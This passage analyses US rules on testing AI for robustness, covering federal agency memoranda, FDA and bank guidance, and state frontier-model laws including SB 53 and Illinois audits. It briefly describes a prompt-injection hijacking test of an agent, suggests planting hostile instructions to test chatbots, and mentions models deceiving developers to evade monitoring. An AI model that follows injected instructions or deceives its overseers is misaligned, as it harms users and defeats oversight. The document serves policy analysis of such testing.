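The monitoring duty comes closest to requiring natural robustness. Agencies must design their monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its data or its context of use. For example, if a veterans' hospital buys a new X-ray machine, the hospital's monitoring should show whether the software now misses more cases.

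The memorandum covers adversarial robustness less thoroughly. It lists outputs that are "unreliable, ineffective, or not robust" as a source of risk, along with deliberate manipulation of an AI system, but none of the minimum practices expressly requires an agency to attack its own system. An agency that tested a fraud detector only on old claims could argue that it had done its pre-deployment testing. That argument is weak, because fraudsters adapt and the test has to reflect real-world outcomes, but a clear duty to try attacks would have ruled it out.

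Agencies often buy AI without being able to inspect the model. They must then test it either by sending queries to the service and observing the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. The first method is safer for the agency because it runs the test itself.

An independent reviewer, meaning someone in the same agency who did not help develop the system, must examine the impact assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk and signs the assessment, but the memorandum does not give the reviewer a veto.

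### Waivers, pilots and the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place. If a high-impact use did not comply by then, the agency had to safely stop using the AI.

A pilot programme is exempt from the practices if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer has certified it, people can opt out when possible, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must review each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

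Agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI. For deployed high-impact uses, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires them to answer mostly multiple-choice questions about testing, independent review, monitoring and fail-safes. Readers can learn that an agency tested its software, but usually not which conditions it tried or how many errors it found.

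An agency whose system fails a test faces no automatic penalty beyond the duty to fix the system or stop using it. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone wrongly refused a benefit by a faulty system would have to sue under another law. Pressure on a reluctant agency comes mostly from OMB, Congress and the inspectors general, who audit agencies from within the government.

### What suppliers have to accept

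A second memorandum of the same day, OMB's M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), involves companies that sell AI to the government in the testing. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memorandum, and to renewals of older contracts after that date. It does not cover common commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text.

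Before awarding a contract, an agency must test the proposed systems as far as practicable. The contract must then let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. These terms matter most for a robustness test:

- In an independent evaluation, the agency must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system will meet in use, and the vendor should not have access to them.
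- The vendor must give the agency enough access and time to complete the evaluation. The agency may let the vendor run the test instead, but must then watch closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.
- The contract must describe the vendor's own testing procedures, and it must not stop the agency from sharing the methods or results internally.

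Keeping test data from the vendor keeps the software from being trained on it. Suppose an agency buys software to sort disability claims and tests it on 500 past claims. If the vendor has already trained the software on those claims, the software may score 98% by memorising them and do much worse on next month's claims. M-25-21 also allows an agency that cannot see the model to give the vendor test data, which conflicts with the secrecy rule. An agency that has to do this should at least write new test cases for each round.

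OMB also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor installs it, and to have the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short. It does not require either step, although an update can change a system's behaviour as much as a new scanner can.

The contract must also ensure compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact AI. A vendor may therefore have to help with tests under its contract that the law would not otherwise require of it, and can lose the business or face a claim for breach if it refuses. A later OMB memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), added contract terms for language models, but these concern bias.

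### How agencies have complied

Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, of which 445 (12%) were high-impact. More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on risk, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Where a field was blank, outsiders could not tell whether the agency had tested the system. The agency may have run the test without recording it, and agencies prepared many of these inventories before the April deadline.

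The Department of Justice was late by its own account. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported before the deadline that none of the FBI's nine high-impact AI uses had a completed impact assessment.

After the deadline, reporters for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* contacted 28 agencies and found large differences:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had moved four other uses back to development or retired them.
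- The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short.
- NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.
- The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.
- The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not posted updated inventories.

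Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it also listed the tool as not high-impact.

An agency can avoid the practices more easily by deciding that a use is not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two office assistants based on Microsoft's Copilot. That seems reasonable, since a tool for drafting emails is seldom a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. Other cases are more doubtful. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had counted as risky under the Biden rules in 2024 but not in 2025. Nine of them were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and the 32 included tools that sort threats at FBI field offices.

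Agencies also listed 110 uses that were presumed to be high-impact but, in their judgement, did not meet the definition. That is about one for every four uses they accepted as high-impact. Many said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called this test "extremely narrow as a definition". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policies, said it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

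Friedler's test would be easier to apply, but it would also catch a tool that only puts a case file in date order. Part of the trouble is how people read the existing test. M-25-21 refers to "a principal basis", which allows several, such as a risk score and an officer's interview notes. M-25-22 restates the definition with "the primary basis", which suggests there can be only one. An agency that follows the second wording will leave out systems that the first covers. OMB could fix this by correcting one word.

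The definition of high-impact AI was still being worked out later in 2026. In August, the government's human resources agency advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That may be right for a tool that checks whether a form is complete, but if software ranks 2,000 applications and the recruiter reads only the top 50, it has in effect rejected the other 1,950. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes how, in September, an inspector general told the Small Business Administration, which had reported no high-impact uses, to classify its systems better.

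### What the FDA expects from device makers

Software that analyses medical images to help with a diagnosis is a medical device under US law, so the maker of the X-ray software normally needs the FDA's permission to sell it. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. FDA staff examine the evidence, though accredited outside reviewers can do the first review for some devices. The check is therefore external, unlike the agencies' reviews of their own AI.

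In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what a submission for an AI-enabled device should contain. It recommends testing on data that are independent of the training data and represent the patients and hospitals that will use the device. It also recommends that makers report results for relevant subgroups, such as patients of different ages and sexes, and for different sites and equipment.

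An average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the X-ray software finds 855 of 900 tuberculosis cases on images from one type of scanner and 75 of 100 on images from another. Its overall detection rate is 93%, but it misses a quarter of the cases on images from the second type. The overall figure would badly mislead a hospital that owns only that type.

The draft also covers drift, the gradual change in patients, equipment or medical practice that can make a model less accurate. It encourages makers to plan how they will monitor performance after sale and respond to a decline. Its examples of cybersecurity threats include data poisoning, evasion, model theft and drift that an attacker causes. Makers should explain which controls address these threats and how they tested those controls.

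FDA guidance is not binding, even in final form, and a maker may use another method if it satisfies the law. A draft has even less weight, so a company should check for a final version before preparing a submission. Some cybersecurity duties, however, come from a federal statute. Since 2023, it has required makers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, along with a list of the device's software components.

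Retraining a device's model may require a new submission to the FDA if it changes the device significantly. Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan contains a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

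The maker of the X-ray software could therefore plan in advance to retrain it on images from new scanners, as it could under the EU's AI Act. If the retrained software passes the tests in the protocol, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. If it fails, the maker must keep the old version or seek permission for a different change.

If the evidence in a submission is inadequate, the FDA can ask for more or refuse permission. After sale, makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. The FDA can send a warning letter, press for a recall or go to court to have the product seized.

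Even with FDA permission, the Department of Veterans Affairs must test the X-ray software for use in its own hospitals, because M-25-21 presumes that the medically relevant functions of devices are high-impact. The maker's test results would be a good starting point, but they may not cover the department's scanners or patients.

### How banks tested models under the 2011 guidance

Banks had detailed guidance on testing models long before agencies and device makers did. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, mainly for banks with more than $1 billion in assets.

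SR 11-7 relied on "effective challenge", criticism from people who understood the model and had the standing to get it changed. Validators were to be independent of those who built or used the model, though they could work for the same bank. They examined the model's theory and data, monitored how it worked in practice and compared its predictions with actual outcomes.

Several of the tests in SR 11-7 are robustness tests, although they go by other names. In a sensitivity analysis, the tester changes an input slightly and measures how much the output changes. Suppose a credit model estimates that an applicant has a 4% chance of default. Lowering the applicant's yearly income from $50,000 to $49,500 might reasonably raise that figure to 4.1%. If the figure rises to 9%, the model is probably unstable, and a small typing error could lead a bank to deny someone a loan.

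A stress test uses extreme values, such as an unemployment rate of 15%, to find the point where the model stops giving reasonable answers. Sensitivity analysis would probably miss that point because it makes only small changes around ordinary conditions.

Comparing predictions with results shows whether the model still works. If the credit model predicts that 4% of 2,000 borrowers will default, the bank should expect about 80 defaults. Assuming that borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation is

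$$\sqrt{2000 \times 0.04 \times 0.96} \approx 8.8$$

A total of 120 defaults is more than four standard deviations above the prediction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, defaults are not fully independent, since a recession affects many borrowers at once. The validator would have to find out whether the model had become worse at ranking borrowers or the economy had worsened. The bank might then adjust the model, limit its use or replace it.

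SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year. It fits natural robustness better than adversarial robustness because its standard tests do not account for an attacker. A fraud detector could pass all of them and still miss criminals who split a large transfer into many small ones.

Banks validated their own models, and government examiners could then inspect that work. SR 11-7 was guidance rather than law, but examiners judged banks against it and could press them to correct weaknesses. Banks and their suppliers relied heavily on the guidance, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes.

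### What changed for banks in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew related documents, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and its model risk handbook for examiners.

The new guidance still covers development testing, validation, monitoring, governance and models bought from suppliers, according to the bulletin that announced it, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk describes the approach as more "principles-based", meaning that banks have more freedom to decide how thorough their tests should be. The supervisors expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too.

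The larger change is that an examiner cannot fault a bank simply for departing from the guidance, for example by skipping a sensitivity analysis. The OCC states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act against unsafe or unsound practices under general banking law, so a bank that loses money through an untested model could still face action. But the examiner would have to show that the bank's conduct was unsafe, which is harder than pointing to a missing test.

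The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the supervisors consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It still appears to cover other machine learning. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates, which describes a typical credit-scoring or fraud-detection system. A mortgage-advice chatbot that runs on a language model would fall outside the guidance.

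The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the general expectations for risk management and governance still apply to banks' use of generative AI despite this exclusion. Those expectations are much less specific about tests, and an opinion article in American Banker complains that bankers have to work out many questions about AI for themselves.

Waiting makes some sense because the old tests do not transfer directly to chatbots. A validator can compare a credit model's output with later defaults, but a chatbot's answer may have no single correct version. Even so, the exclusion leaves banks with the least guidance for the systems whose behaviour is hardest to predict. In the meantime, a bank could adapt the older methods. For example, it could ask its chatbot the same mortgage question in 50 wordings and count how often the advice changes. It could also plant hostile instructions in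 a customer's document to see whether the chatbot follows them.

When they issued the revision, the supervisors said they planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. The request would not require testing, but the answers could lead to separate guidance on these systems.

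## What must developers of frontier models do in the US?

No federal statute requires developers of frontier models to test them for robustness; the binding requirements come from states. California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it since January 2026. New York's version takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will add a yearly outside audit in 2028. The federal government relies mostly on agreements and promises, most recently a September 2026 pledge by six companies to bring in outside auditors.

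### The federal reporting duty and its end

For less than 15 months, developers had a federal duty to report test results. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers had to give the government the results of their red-team tests and explain how they were reducing the risks and protecting their models' parameters from theft.

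The order set no passing standard, so a developer whose safeguards failed every test could comply by reporting the failures. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### What CAISI tests by agreement

The government still tests frontier models, with the developers' consent, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute and shifted its focus to national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

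Under these agreements, CAISI staff test a model and tell the company what they found. The company decides what to change and when to release. Unlike the European Commission, CAISI cannot block a release or impose a fine under these agreements. The federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) did not change this, since it applies mainly to government, not the private sector.

The tests can still be demanding. In January 2025 the institute described an attempt to hijack an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with instructions hidden in the data the agent read. The success rate rose from 11% with the strongest existing attack to 81% with the strongest new one, which red-teamers developed for the exercise. A company that tried only the published attacks would have badly overestimated the agent's robustness.

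### How California arrived at a law without audits

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, to be able to shut a model down completely, and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that the bill selected models only by size and cost, though a smaller model in a risky setting could do as much harm, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

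Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, returned with SB 53 in 2025. He based the new bill on an expert report that stressed transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. One draft still required yearly outside audits. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, these would have started only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The version Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 no longer required them.

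### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that train a general model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. By the rule of thumb for the EU threshold, a model with 400 billion parameters would exceed this limit if it trained on about 42 trillion tokens. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A company that only fine-tunes someone else's large model is probably not covered, because the definition is based on the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use.

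Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a frontier AI framework that describes, among other things, how they:

- decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- reduce those risks, and review the safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
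- use third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the safeguards
- protect unreleased models from theft or tampering
- respond to serious incidents

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law therefore does not cover a chatbot that is merely unreliable, and the EU's Code of Practice mostly does not either.

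The statute makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework, but does not mention jailbreaks or adversarial testing. If the framework promises that outside experts will attack the safeguards for two weeks before every release, a developer that skips this step to launch sooner breaks the law. Skipping it would not be a violation if the framework said only that the developer "may consult" outsiders.

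This gives developers a reason to promise little. Publication partly offsets this, because customers and journalists can compare companies' frameworks. A developer that weakens its framework must also publish the new version within 30 days and justify any material change.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and state how far third-party evaluators were involved, though they need not involve any. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

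SB 53 is clearer than the EU's AI Act about models that never go on sale. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

### Incident reports and penalties in California

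A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition covers:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to the model's parameters that leads to death or injury
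- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

These conditions are narrow. The known damage from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face falls well short of the thresholds for death, injury and property damage. OpenAI's duty to report it would probably have depended on whether the agents deceived the company itself, and on how much the deception raised the risk of catastrophe.

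Under SB 53, only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's limit of 3% would be $300 million. SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller companies with frontier models must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

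The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. It protects employees who report dangers. This matters because SB 53 doesn't send inspectors to check test logs, so someone on the safety team may be the only person able to tell the state that a published result was wrong.

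### New York copies the model and shortens the deadline

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. The final text dates from 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes its computing and revenue thresholds from California, along with most of its wording on frameworks and transparency reports.

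New York will require developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can write further rules on reporting and publication, which could matter for robustness if it later asks for the number of attacks tried and the share that succeeded.

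Summaries of New York's RAISE Act can be out of date, so their dates are worth checking. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still describes New York's test as including $100 million in computing costs and a catastrophe of 100 casualties, criteria that the March amendment replaced. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that New York requires one independent audit, but the lawyers' comparisons in Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) find no audit duty there.

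### Illinois requires the first outside audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require frontier developers to undergo outside audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, otherwise resembles the laws of California and New York. The main differences, most of them from Latham & Watkins' comparison, are:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
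| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration, 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

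The audit duty applies to large frontier developers from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but no payment may depend on the result.

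The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the auditor's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

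According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards. Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release a model if red-teamers get past its biological weapons filter in more than one of 1,000 attempts. The auditor can count the attempts in the logs, check who ran them and find out who approved the release. If the company promises only "rigorous testing", the auditor has little to measure compliance against.

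It is also unclear whether an auditor may attack the model. The right of access covers "materials", and an auditor could argue that checking a claim about safeguards reasonably requires trying to break them. But the lawyers' accounts of the act don't mention an express power for auditors to run their own tests, which EU notified bodies have.

PYMNTS reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois was asking private firms to make highly subjective safety judgements without clear national standards. But OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill, and it passed the state's House unanimously. The objection is weaker where a company's framework contains precise promises, because the auditor can check the company's conduct against them. But the law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, and few exist for frontier model safety, so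 two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company had "substantially" complied.

Latham & Watkins also expects auditors to be scarce, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before 2028. Cooley warns that an audit report can show regulators a company's weaknesses and become evidence in a lawsuit, and advises developers to consider early how legal privilege applies. That advice is reasonable for a company, but the published report will be less useful to everyone else if lawyers keep the frankest findings privileged.

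### Washington's campaign against state laws

The Trump administration wants a single federal policy and opposes state laws of this kind. An early attempt in Congress failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, the president signed an executive order that Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes as aimed at limiting state AI regulation. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The White House (2026) then proposed a national policy framework for AI, but the proposal does not displace state law.

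An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so developers should treat the state duties as binding until then. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The complaint that these laws form a "patchwork" is partly right, because a developer may have to report one incident to three states on two different deadlines. But the three laws share the same thresholds and nearly the same framework, so a company can write one document and report every incident within 72 hours. Each law also lets the state accept equivalent federal rules in place of some of its own. California can do this only for incident reports, while Latham & Watkins thinks a federal framework with audits could satisfy more of the Illinois law.

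### Early government access under the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models before release. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the process works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's hacking abilities, and a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model".
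2. A developer may ask whether its model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency decides.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The 30-day period comes before the release to partners and does not set how long the public has to wait. The tests measure how well a model can attack other systems, not whether its own safeguards resist attack. An outside auditor could not easily repeat the tests because the benchmarks are secret.

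The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but later events have made the scheme look less voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The order's text alone is therefore a poor guide to what happens if a developer declines.

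### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The two-page document calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By then the White House was listing SpaceX in place of xAI, both of which Elon Musk runs.

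| Layer | Task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep models from hacking or entering other systems unintentionally | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems found | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
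| Independent board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before any testing has taken place. The minimum standards are the companies' own internal standards, which are due a month after the hiring deadline. An auditor who starts in January may have to wait for these standards or help write them, and helping would compromise the auditor's later judgement of whether they are any good.

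The Accord carries no penalties, and Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

State law may make the promises more enforceable than the Accord does. If a large developer writes the outside audit into its California framework, skipping the audit violates SB 53. A developer that falsely announced an independent audit of its safeguards against catastrophic risk could also break California's rule on misleading statements. Neither rule applies to a company that never put the commitment in its framework and drops it openly.

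### Who counts as an auditor?

The Accord does not define who may do the outside assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it now reviews. Another might agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks, and customers would still read the favourable report as endorsing the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work.

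*I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary from another audit firm, A-LIGN, makes a similar request. It argues that a credible market would also keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms stand to gain from such rules. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and requiring accreditation would shut out some competitors, perhaps including research groups that know the models better.

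Their central point is still right, and anyone can check it against the Accord's terms. Illinois has already written rules on auditors' financial interests, payment and competence in a few paragraphs. The six companies could adopt those rules now, and most of them will probably need an auditor who meets the rules in 2028 anyway.

### The case for a voluntary approach

President Trump defended self-policing by saying that frontier models are so complex that outsiders find it hard to get into them, and that law enforcement would catch people who misuse them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord a start and not the last step. The Accord itself says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

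Speed is a better argument for a voluntary scheme. The companies promised to have auditors in place about three months after signing, while Illinois's first audits are due in 2028 and the EU still has no robustness standard. A voluntary scheme can also change its tests within weeks when a new kind of attack appears. If nobody yet knows which audit methods work, a statute could lock in bad ones.

The argument from complexity is harder to accept. If outsiders struggle to understand a model, they need more access to it, and a promise without a right of access lets the company decide how much they get. Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harms. The race is the main weakness of any pledge, because a company that delays a launch for an auditor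 falls behind one that does not. Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer are outside the Accord.

### Bills in Congress and lawsuits in California

Three proposals in Congress would replace promises with duties, though none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to the AI policy newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models:

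- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before an advanced model's release.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions of their models that harm third parties.

None of them would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits would continue under all three.

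Courts may act sooner. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Duball describes a private class action over the same incident that relies on California's law against computer fraud. No court has ruled on either claim. If the state's case goes to trial, the judge or jury may have to decide what precautions a careful developer would have taken before running such a test. SB 53 leaves that question to each developer's own framework.

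## When do US state laws and consumer protection reward or require testing?

Most US state laws on automated decisions target discrimination, so they cover robustness only when a system's failures harm one group more than another. Suppose an employer's video interview software misunderstands applicants who have cheap microphones. The employer may be breaking the law if most of those applicants belong to one ethnic group, but these laws hardly apply if they are a random mix of people. Illinois, for example, has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

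Consumer protection law comes closer to addressing robustness because it covers any claim about how well a product works. A company that advertises a level of performance needs evidence for it, though the law doesn't generally require companies to test.

### Colorado's defence for companies that test

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The law covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Deployers also had to assess the impact of their systems every year.

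The act gave companies an affirmative defence if they met two conditions. The company had to discover and cure the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or red-teaming, or an internal review. It also had to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. The burden of proof was on the company.

A lender, for instance, could have sent its credit model pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. If the model offered worse terms to applicants with names common in one ethnic group, the lender could have retrained it, kept the records and raised the defence if the attorney general sued. Testing the model with typing errors or forged documents would have supported the defence only if it exposed a violation, which in practice usually meant discrimination. A lender that tested carefully and found nothing could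 not have used the defence and would have had to argue instead that the testing showed reasonable care.

No company could ever use this defence, because Colorado replaced the act before it took effect. The act was due to start in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reported. The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, and on 27 April a federal magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the act, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

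Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's pending lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Companies will have to inform people and keep records, and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation. But the law drops the earlier act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and its impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

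Without that duty, the old defence no longer serves a purpose. The lender still has a reason to run its paired applications because ordinary civil rights law still applies in Colorado, but it no longer gets a specific legal reward for doing so.

### The Texas version

Texas adopted a similar defence in 2025, in the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A court may not hold a company liable under the act if the company discovers its violation through:

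- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including adversarial testing or red-teaming
- following guidelines from state agencies
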